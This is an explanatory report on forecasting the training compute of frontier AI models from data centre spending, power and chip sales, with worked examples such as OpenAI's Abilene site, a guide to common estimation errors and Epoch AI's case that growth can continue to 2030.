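# Forecasting AI training compute from data centre investment: methods, disagreements and what can be known

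## Training compute and the money that pays for it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is the usual measure of a model's scale, and it is expensive because it requires tens of thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, cooling and as much electricity as a city. Companies have to plan and pay for that equipment long before they can train anything on it, so researchers use announced spending to estimate how large future models will be. Many of the outside estimates in this field come from the databases of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Its *AI data centers* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of the gross domestic product of the United States in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom.

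### What a training run involves

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for a given input. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the result, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. A training run is one such process from beginning to end, and the training system is the set of chips that work on it together, at one site or several. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do tasks. It needs the same sort of chips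 but does not count towards training compute.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The literature writes large totals in shorthand, so 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations that a chip or data centre can do per second.

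GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, shows how far a training run can fall short of its chips' peak speed. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, the run used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each A100 can do about 3e14 FLOP/s, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates a peak speed of about 7.5e18 FLOP/s for the whole system. At that speed, it would have done about 6e25 FLOP in 95 days. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, a third as much, because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak speed that a system achieves in practice is called utilisation, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs.

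Chips differ in speed, so analysts express a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s (the A100's successor) with the same total peak speed. Peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers the chip is processing. An H100 does about 1e15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 2e15 with 8-bit numbers. Two analysts who agree on which chips a system used and how long it ran can therefore differ by a factor of two on the size of the run if they assume different precisions.

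### Why compute serves as the measure of scale

Developers spend heavily on training compute mainly because of scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate how well a model predicts text to its size, the amount of training data and the compute used. In a passage that Willison (2023) reposted, the AI researcher Sam Bowman explained that these laws let a research team propose a training project costing many millions of dollars and be reasonably confident that it would produce a valuable system. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and call this growth a major driver of improvements in capability.

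Training compute is best read as a measure of what goes into a model, and it is a looser guide to what the model can do than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues credit larger training runs with most of the past decade's advances, but they add that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Newer models do not always use more training compute, either. GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* connects this with a shift of effort into post-training that could not continue at that pace for much more than a year.

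Training compute also appeals to forecasters because outsiders can see the buildings, cooling equipment and substations it requires, whereas they cannot see a developer's algorithms or data. They also know roughly what the hardware costs, and that hardware limits the number of operations anyone can perform with it.

### Who builds, who owns and who rents

Nvidia sells the most widely used AI chips, but Google and Amazon have their own designs, the TPU and the Trainium. TPUs alone are now a large business. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

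The biggest buyers of chips are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data centre companies: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that these four and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave also buy chips and rent them out, and companies such as Crusoe develop the campuses that house the chips. All these firms record their spending on chips and buildings as capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets.

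Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026) and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so compute is an ongoing expense for them. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

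Google and Meta own their machines and train on them, but neither gives its AI laboratory all of them. Google rents a large part of its compute to outside customers, and Meta needs many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), now also rents out compute. It owns the chips at the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor among the users. Anthropic has also rented all of the older Colossus 1, in a deal that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at up to $15 billion a year.

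This division of labour makes spending harder to use as evidence. At Abilene in Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate building programme, Nvidia made the chips, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI pays to use them. The capital expenditure on the chips is therefore Oracle's. Adding up the budgets of Oracle and the hyperscalers shows how much hardware is on the way, but not which developer will get it or whether anyone will train a large model on it. Even after a site opens, outsiders often do not know for certain who is using the machines.

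### From investment decision to released model

The sequence begins when a company, or more often a group of partners, arranges finance and picks a site with land, permits and electricity. Electricity can take the longest. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* reports that US developers wait an average of four years between requesting a grid connection and receiving power, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Developers of the largest AI sites have found ways to start sooner. Abilene, for example, relied at first on on-site gas turbines, with a larger grid supply to follow.

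The next stage is construction, and the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), using Epoch AI's data, reports that gigawatt-scale AI sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. Colossus 1 is at the fast extreme. Its original system of 100,000 H100s took 122 days "from start to finish", according to Musk (Fortune, 2024), although others had told xAI that the project would need two years.

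Once the roof is on, crews install cooling, power equipment and racks (cabinets that each hold dozens of chips), then connect the network. Epoch AI assumes this takes 150 days when it has no better evidence. The chips arrive late in this process and are put to use quickly. In May 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that it took about three months from the delivery of hardware to the first income from it, and by the end of that year the gap was down to weeks.

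The developer can then train a model, and Epoch AI assumes that training runs last between two and nine months. The model is released after a further delay. When Epoch AI matches developers' spending on compute to particular models, it pairs each period of spending with the models released one quarter later.

Abilene shows the steps in order. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* infers the dates from satellite images, official filings and company statements. Land clearing for the first two of eight buildings began around the end of May 2024, about eight months before OpenAI announced Stargate. Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025. By July OpenAI was running early training work on them, according to a company statement carried by the American Public Power Association. The first building was fully operational in late September, sixteen months after the clearing began, and the second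 in late December. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that the company was "training right now on the first site in Abilene", according to *GPT-6*, an online compilation of statements about that model. Altman did not name the model in training. On 29 April OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had trained GPT-5.5, then its newest model, at the site.

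It took 23 months to go from bare land to the release of GPT-5.5, when only two of the campus's eight buildings were operating, with a quarter of the planned power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings opened around 1 November 2026, bringing the campus to 824 megawatts, about a million H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Most of that money will therefore support models released after GPT-5.5.

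Adding up the typical durations shows how far ahead spending can inform a forecast of training compute. A company that breaks ground today and takes one to two years to build can release a model from the site in roughly a year and a half to three years. Chips that go into a finished hall can contribute to a model within about six to fifteen months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of the $44 billion needed per gigawatt of server power. This hardware arrives last, so the shorter timeline probably applies to more of the money spent in any one year. Spending on land, building shells and power contracts is smaller but gives earlier notice of future compute.

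### How large past runs have been

Developers seldom publish how much compute their largest training runs use, so almost all the available figures are outside estimates. Their disclosures tend to be fragmentary. In 2025, for example, Anthropic told a writer that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (note reproduced in Willison, 2025).

GPT-4.5 is a reasonable marker for the generation of models trained in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, those ranges give 1e26 to 6e26 FLOP, with 3e26 near the middle. The most recent figure for 2026 comes from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Nesov estimates 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest models and gives Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example.

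| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Likely training system | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (trained 2022) | about 2e25 | 25,000 A100s | Outside estimate, from leaked data |
| GPT-4.5 (2024 generation) | about 3e26 | 40,000–100,000 H100s | Outside estimate, from system size and duration |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5e26 | about 100,000 H100-equivalents | Outside estimate, from company statements |
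| Largest models of 2026, probably including Mythos 5 | about 1.3e27 | 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium 2 chips | Outside estimate, from probable capacity |

xAI's Grok 4 is still the largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to perform as many operations. The compute figure for Grok 4 relies on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. The GPT-4 entry is weaker still, with Epoch AI's lowest confidence grade, "speculative", for which the 90% interval extends a factor of 31 either side of the stated value. The grade reflects the least certain of three recorded quantities (compute, model size and amount of data), so the compute may be known more precisely.

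The 2026 figure needs particular care because nobody outside the companies observed the run. Nesov estimates it from the total power that a leading developer probably had in late 2025, assuming that about 300 megawatts of it went into pre-training for three months at 40% utilisation. Forecasts also infer run size from capacity, so it would be circular to cite this figure as proof that the inference works. The estimate also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, at which 100,000 H100s do 6e26 FLOP in three months, compared with 3e26 at 16-bit. Part of the rise between the second and last rows of the table may therefore be due to a change in number format.

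Taken at face value, the table shows a 65-fold increase in training compute between GPT-4 and the models of 2026, or a little over threefold a year. Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models since 2020 is steeper, at about fivefold a year, but the errors in the individual estimates are large enough to explain the difference. The capacity for larger runs exists. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest single data centre could have completed more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

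### Two questions about the future

The size of the largest training runs in 2027, in 2028 and at the end of the decade depends on how much companies spend, how much computing a dollar buys and what share of the resulting capacity a developer gives to one run. Next year's capacity is nearly certain at a data centre that already has its cooling equipment in place, but future capacity is much less certain at a campus that has only a press release and an option on some land. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites OpenAI's withdrawal from a planned expansion at Abilene as evidence that plans can change even after building has begun.

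The data centre capacity a company has secured can be much larger than the capacity it is using. When OpenAI launched Stargate in January 2025, it committed to securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, and in April 2026 it announced that it had already passed that mark. By its own figures, it was using 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025.

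## How a spending commitment becomes an estimate of training compute

Converting a sum of money into training compute takes four further numbers: what each chip costs in working order, how fast it is, what share of that speed the run achieves, and how long the run lasts. They combine like this:

training compute = (dollars for the system ÷ all-in cost per chip) × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

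The term in brackets is the number of chips. Multiplying it by the speed of one chip gives the peak speed of the training system, and the last two terms turn that speed into a total number of operations.

*EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on an open language model far smaller than those in the table above, includes nearly every term needed to test the second half of the formula. The developers used about 250,000 chip-hours on A100s, assumed a peak speed of 3.12e14 FLOP/s per chip, and measured an average utilisation of about 21%. Since 250,000 hours is 9e8 seconds, the formula gives 5.9e22 FLOP. The developers added up the phases of training separately and got 5.7e22. An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation would have got 1.1e23, almost twice as much. In one stage, utilisation fell to about 8%. The developers explain that post-training makes poor use of chips, partly because the model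 has to generate text during training. If the same is true for large developers, 40% is too high for a run that includes a lot of post-training.

### What a chip costs

The all-in cost covers the chip, its server, networking, the building, and the power and cooling equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), itemises this cost for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The rack costs about $3 million. Electrical systems add $530,000, cooling $380,000, the building $240,000, land $120,000 and other items $240,000, for a total of about $4.5 million per rack, or $62,500 per chip. The figure excludes dedicated power plants, so a site with its own gas turbines would cost more.

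These prices apply to buyers of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. A forecaster who applies Nvidia prices to Google's budget will therefore underestimate Google's compute.

A company's total capital expenditure also can't be treated as spending on training systems, because it pays for other things too. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business rather than to generative AI.

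Many commitments are promises to rent chips. For these, the first step is to divide the yearly payment by the price of a chip-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives the number of chips. The price depends heavily on the type of contract. Carpinelli and colleagues found that cloud companies listed an NVL72 rack at $756 to $1,152 an hour in October 2025, or $10.50 to $16 per chip. For multi-year contracts, Epoch AI uses $3.30 per chip-hour, from an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey. The lower price is the right one for a developer that commits to renting for several years.

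IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) reports that OpenAI committed to pay Oracle an average of about $60 billion a year. Renting one chip at $3.30 an hour costs $28,900 a year, so that payment would rent about 2.1 million chips. The two companies had also announced plans for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. According to CIO Dive, this would bring Stargate's capacity under development to over 5 gigawatts and about 2 million chips, or roughly 2.5 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, 4.5 gigawatts would power 1.8 million chips. If the payments are for that capacity, the estimates from spending and from power agree to within about 15%.

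### The Abilene calculation

Before any buildings at the Abilene site had opened, Vladimir Nesov estimated what OpenAI could train there in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He expected the site to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, at an all-in cost of about $4 million per rack.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of racks | 400,000–500,000 chips ÷ 72 | 5,600–6,900 |
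| Cost of the system | racks × $4 million | $22–28 billion |
| Peak speed | about 440,000 chips × 2.5e15 FLOP/s | 1.1e21 FLOP/s |
| Speed in practice | peak speed × 40% utilisation | 4.4e20 FLOP/s |
| Length of run | 3.5 months | 9.2e6 seconds |
| Training compute | speed in practice × seconds | about 4e27 FLOP |

Nesov worked from chips to dollars, but someone who knows only the budget can reverse the calculation. At $4 million per rack, each chip costs about $55,600, so $25 billion buys 450,000 chips. The remaining steps are the same, and the resulting estimate of training compute is about 13 times the one for GPT-4.5, with both in 16-bit arithmetic.

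Now that the site has all its buildings, the hardware half of the estimate can be checked. Epoch AI puts Abilene's peak speed at 2.02e21 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips run half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the site's 16-bit peak is 1.0e21, about 8% below Nesov's figure. Epoch AI's estimate also implies about 400,000 chips, the bottom of his range.

He did less well on cost. Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion, or about $78,000 per chip, is above the top of his range. Epoch AI calculates it from the site's power, at $38 billion per gigawatt for any type of chip, rather than from reported spending. Part of the gap with the Bank of Italy figure may come from networking between racks, which Epoch AI includes and Carpinelli and colleagues do not list separately. The three sources give about $56,000, $62,500 and $78,000 per chip for broadly the same thing. A $25 billion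 budget would buy about 320,000 chips at the highest price and 450,000 at the lowest.

For spending in later years, the forecaster also has to allow for price-performance, meaning how much computing speed a dollar buys. Nesov compared Abilene with systems of 100,000 H100s from 2024. The cost of 1e15 FLOP/s fell from about $45,000 in those systems to $22,000 at Abilene, so price-performance improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which matches Epoch AI's long-run trend of 1.39. At that rate, $25 billion spent two years after Abilene would buy about twice as much speed as it would at Abilene's prices. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the same method in an online tool that converts a path of future spending into FLOP, assuming that operations per dollar keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate. Price-performance jumps with each new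 generation of chips, so the trend is more reliable over several years than in any single year.

### Starting from power

Companies often announce a site's power in gigawatts without stating its cost. The number of chips is then the site's power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. Epoch AI uses 1,833 watts per GB200 chip for the server and adds 14% for the other equipment, for a total of about 2,090 watts. Abilene's 824 megawatts are therefore enough for 394,000 chips. With the utilisation and training duration that Nesov assumes, these chips would perform 3.6e27 FLOP, close to his estimate of 4e27.

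That calculation uses IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment alone. Announcements often give the power of the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI assumes that the facility needs 1.2 times the IT power at hyperscalers' sites and 1.4 times elsewhere. Abilene's announced capacity of 1.2 gigawatts is for the whole facility, and treating it as IT power would give an estimate of 574,000 chips, almost 50% more than the site holds. Costs per gigawatt also depend on which equipment the power figure covers. Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power is equivalent to $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power and roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

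When a company publishes no power figure, Epoch AI estimates one from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses leaves it as heat, so Epoch AI counts the cooling units outside the buildings and measures their fans. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, this gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The method fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. It now expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

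*A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), gives the power of the company's entire fleet as 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and 1.9 for the end of 2025. Converting the 2025 figure into a number of chips requires an assumption about which chips they were. If they were all H100s, which need about 1,450 watts each, 1.9 gigawatts would have powered 1.3 million. If they were all GB200s, it would have powered 910,000, but each GB200 is as fast as 2.5 H100s, so the fleet would have come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

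The true mix is somewhere in between. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. This gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval allows for rounding in OpenAI's figures and for a one in ten chance that they refer to facility power rather than IT power. Epoch AI thinks IT power is more likely because the industry usually quotes it, and because facility power would imply a surprisingly small fleet of just over a million H100-equivalents. The second reason depends on an expectation about the fleet size, which is the quantity being estimated, so an independent check is valuable.

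Media reports put OpenAI's cloud computing bill at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, it reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.50 to $2.00 per H100-equivalent-hour, a plausible range given contract prices at the time, that would be enough to rent 1.4 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's fuller version of the calculation gives 1.64 million, 6% below its estimate from power. Its estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power, although their ranges overlap.

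The agreement for 2025 is good evidence because the power figures and the spending reports are separate pieces of information. The two match less well for Anthropic. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. The power figure also comes from a competitor. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's capacity at 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

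Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a ratio of computing to power taken from Abilene will be too low for later sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* projects 4.2 million H100-equivalents for a 2-gigawatt Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, due for completion in late 2028. That is at least 1.7 times as much computing per watt as at Abilene.

### Starting from chip sales

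A third method starts from the accounts of the companies that sell chips. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter, and its executives give a rough idea of how much came from each generation of chips. To estimate how many chips were sold, Epoch AI divides each generation's revenue by an average price taken from press reports and analysts. It uses $22,000 to $30,000 for H100s and H200s (a version with more memory) sold in 2025, and $33,000 to $42,000 for GB200s. These are the prices Nvidia receives for chips, so they are much lower than the all-in costs above.

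In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. Outside China, Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation, called Hopper, and 3 million of the newer Blackwells. The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hoppers, which is 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 15% too low. Huang also said that the Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, which implies $25,000 each. Epoch AI calculates about $126 billion, or closer to $30,000 each. Rounding may explain some of the gap, but an outsider who knew only the revenue would still be unsure of the number of chips by about a fifth.

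Sales data cover the whole market, while Epoch AI's database of individual sites covers an estimated 46% of the AI computing in operation worldwide, with a range of 30 to 79%. But sales data do not show what a buyer does with its chips. To estimate Google DeepMind's fleet, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned at the end of 2025. It assumes that 69% of these, or 3.4 million, were in operation, and assigns 46% of those, or 1.6 million, to DeepMind. Epoch AI says the last step involves significant guesswork, and its final range is 1.0 to 2.6 million.

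Chip sales are most useful for setting an upper limit on training compute, because developers cannot train on more chips than manufacturers have delivered. A commenter on Nesov's post started one step earlier in the supply chain, with chip production. The commenter multiplied growth in production by growth in speed per unit of silicon and in the share of chips used for one run. This gave growth of about 3.4-fold a year in the largest runs over the next three years, compared with 3.55-fold for 2022 to 2026 in Nesov's calculation from training systems and their cost.

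### How the errors multiply

The formula multiplies its terms, so a 20% error in any one of them produces a 20% error in the answer, and several modest errors can compound into a large one. Estimates of Abilene's hardware agree closely, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company will use the site. The table therefore holds Nesov's 1.1e21 FLOP/s fixed and varies only how the site is used.

| Assumption | Low | High | High ÷ low |
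|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the site in the run | half | all | 2 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Length of run | 2 months | 6 months | 3 |
| Training compute | 9e26 FLOP | 9e27 FLOP | 10 |

None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they produce estimates that vary by a factor of ten. Duration contributes most to that range and is the hardest to observe from outside. If a forecaster knows only that the budget is $25 billion, the disagreement over cost per chip widens the range to a factor of about fourteen.

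A tenfold range is pessimistic, since all three assumptions would have to be at the same end of their ranges at once. If the errors are independent, they are usually combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, on a logarithmic scale because the terms multiply. That gives a fourfold range, from about 1.4e27 to 5.5e27 FLOP. Nesov's 4e27 is in the upper half because he assumes one run uses the whole site. However, the errors may not be independent. A developer might devote an entire site to one run for two months but not for six, because it also needs chips to serve customers. In that case, the top of the range is less likely than it would be if the errors were independent.

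Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of the size of any one run. If utilisation, duration and the share of the system used stay about the same from one generation to the next, errors in them cancel when one estimate is divided by another. Nesov puts Abilene's peak speed at about 160 times that of the system that trained GPT-4, a comparison that does not depend on how long either run lasted. The uncertainty also looks smaller when expressed as time. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI finds for frontier language models, the full tenfold range equals about 17 months of growth.

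### Common mistakes

The mistakes below can be larger than the uncertainty in the table, and all of them are avoidable.

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make, because the same money passes through several companies. *One Dollar, Three Income Statements*, by the pseudonymous finance blogger theboringfinanceguy, gives an example. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI owes Oracle more than $300 billion for cloud capacity, and Oracle is spending tens of billions on Nvidia's chips to provide that capacity. Adding OpenAI's commitment to Oracle's capital expenditure counts the same chips twice, and adding Nvidia's investment may count them a third time. Axios' *AI's trillion-dollar data center bet* (2025) reported an earlier, larger plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to build at least 10 gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia's systems.

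Totals compiled by others can also count the same spending twice. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that the bank Morgan Stanley found $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at five large cloud companies and two chipmakers, Nvidia and Broadcom. If a cloud company orders servers from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders the memory to go in them, the total can include both orders even though they lead to one set of servers. The safest method is to count the money only once, when a company buys the chips.

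Gigawatts can be double-counted too. Several data centre companies may ask utilities for power while competing for the same customer, and each request then appears as separate demand. Nat Bullard of the data platform Halcyon told the newsletter Data Center Richness that such requests have probably inflated utilities' published demand figures.

Headlines tend to give a contract's total value, which readers can mistake for annual spending. If OpenAI's $300 billion commitment to Oracle covered a single year, it would rent about 10 million GB200s at $3.30 an hour each, equivalent to 26 million H100s. The entire industry had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Stargate's $500 billion was also a total, spread over four years.

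Even the annual average of a commitment can overstate spending in the early years. Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion through the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates, from the share of revenue that CoreWeave attributed to its largest customers, that Meta was paying at most $800 million a year in early 2026, about a third of the average, because CoreWeave was still bringing the capacity into service.

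Treating a company's total capacity as one training system also leads to an overestimate. Putting OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents into the formula, with 40% utilisation and 3.5 months, gives 6.4e27 FLOP for a run at the end of 2025. That run would have required OpenAI to stop serving ChatGPT, halt its other research and connect chips in many different places. Abilene then had two working buildings with 255,000 H100-equivalents, about a seventh of the company's total, and the same formula gives 9e26 FLOP for them. Using a single site's capacity can also lead to an overestimate, because Epoch AI's *Data centers* counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them.

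Using a speed for the wrong number format can cause even larger errors. Techzine's *Oracle invests $40 billion in Nvidia GB200 superchips for OpenAI* gives the speed of an NVL72 rack as 1.4e18 FLOP/s (1.4 exaFLOPS). Nesov's figure of 2.5e15 per chip comes to 1.8e17 for the same rack, about an eighth as much. The higher speed is for 4-bit numbers, which a chip processes about four times as fast as 16-bit ones. It also includes a doubling for sparsity, a technique that skips calculations involving zeros. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training uses 8-bit numbers without sparsity. Using the higher speed in the formula would make Abilene appear capable of a training run of about 3e28 FLOP.

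Converting to H100-equivalents avoids this problem if the speeds of both chips are given for the same number format. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares 8-bit speeds without sparsity. *Compute Forecast*, from the AI 2027 forecasting scenario, uses total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the format, and gives the H100 a score of about 15,800. The two methods agree for chips whose speed doubles whenever the number of bits halves.

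Chip names can also mislead, because a GB200 "superchip" contains two of the processors that most analysts count as chips. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would buy about 400,000 GB200s for Abilene at a cost of $40 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) counted two processors in each, for a total of 800,000. That total implies a price of $50,000 per processor, which is close to the going rate for NVL72 racks. However, the computing equipment for 800,000 processors would need about 1.7 gigawatts, and the whole site was to have 1.2. Perhaps the order covered more than this site, or the reported cost was wrong. The electricity supply is the better guide for Abilene itself, and it suggests 400,000 processors.

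The remaining mistake is to ignore the time it takes to install chips after Nvidia sells them. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The share in operation is low because sales are growing so fast that many of the chips were sold recently. Technical problems can reduce it further. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months.

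The delay also affects the date of the Abilene estimate. Nesov wrote of a 4e27 FLOP model trained in 2026, but the last two buildings probably did not open until around 1 November of that year, so a 3.5-month run on the full site could not finish before mid-February 2027.

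## The case that growth can continue to about 2030

Epoch AI has made the fullest case that the largest training runs can keep growing at their recent pace until about 2030. Its researchers take past growth as their default forecast and look for anything that would interrupt it. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, concludes that training compute can stay on its exponential trend until 2030 if investment keeps growing. Other forecasters have reached broadly similar conclusions by extrapolating from the largest AI supercomputers or from the output of chip factories.

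### How Epoch AI measures the trend

Epoch AI's database now covers more than 3,700 models, according to its *AI scaling*. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the two methods Epoch AI uses when a developer does not publish a model's training compute. One is the hardware calculation described above. The other is to count the operations in training, which takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4e25 FLOP.

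Epoch AI fitted growth rates to the training compute of models released between 2010 and May 2024. For notable models, which are highly cited, widely used, historically important or record-setting on a well-known test, compute grew 4.1-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For frontier models, which Epoch AI defines as those among the ten largest when released, compute grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but growth slowed to about 4.2-fold after 2018. For the largest language models, compute grew about fivefold a year from mid-2020, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI summarises these results as four- to fivefold growth a year.

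The result depends somewhat on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which play the board game Go, because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the estimated growth at the frontier since 2018 to 3.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI checked the trend by projecting it from GPT-3, which took 3e23 FLOP to train in 2020, to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Growth of four times a year gives 1e25 FLOP and five times a year gives 3e25, while Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2e25. But the data behind those growth rates already included GPT-4. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI got rates between 3.2 and 6.9 times a year, depending on the group of models. Those rates would have predicted between 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP, a ninefold range after less than three years.

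The trend has held up in more recent data. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives compute growth of 5.2-fold a year, about three-quarters of which (on a logarithmic scale) comes from higher spending by developers.

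### The largest run that each constraint would allow

In 2024, Epoch AI examined four things that could stop the trend before 2030: electricity, chip production, training data and communication delays. For each, it estimated how much would be available by 2030, how much one developer could obtain, and how large a training run this would allow. It assumed that one developer could get 10 to 40% of the relevant chips or power. It gave every input a range and combined them in a simulation.

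The target of 2e29 FLOP for 2030 is an extrapolation of the existing trend. The largest training runs in 2024 used around 5e25 FLOP, and fourfold growth each year for six years would bring them to that level.

Epoch AI estimated the power a 2e29 run would need by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

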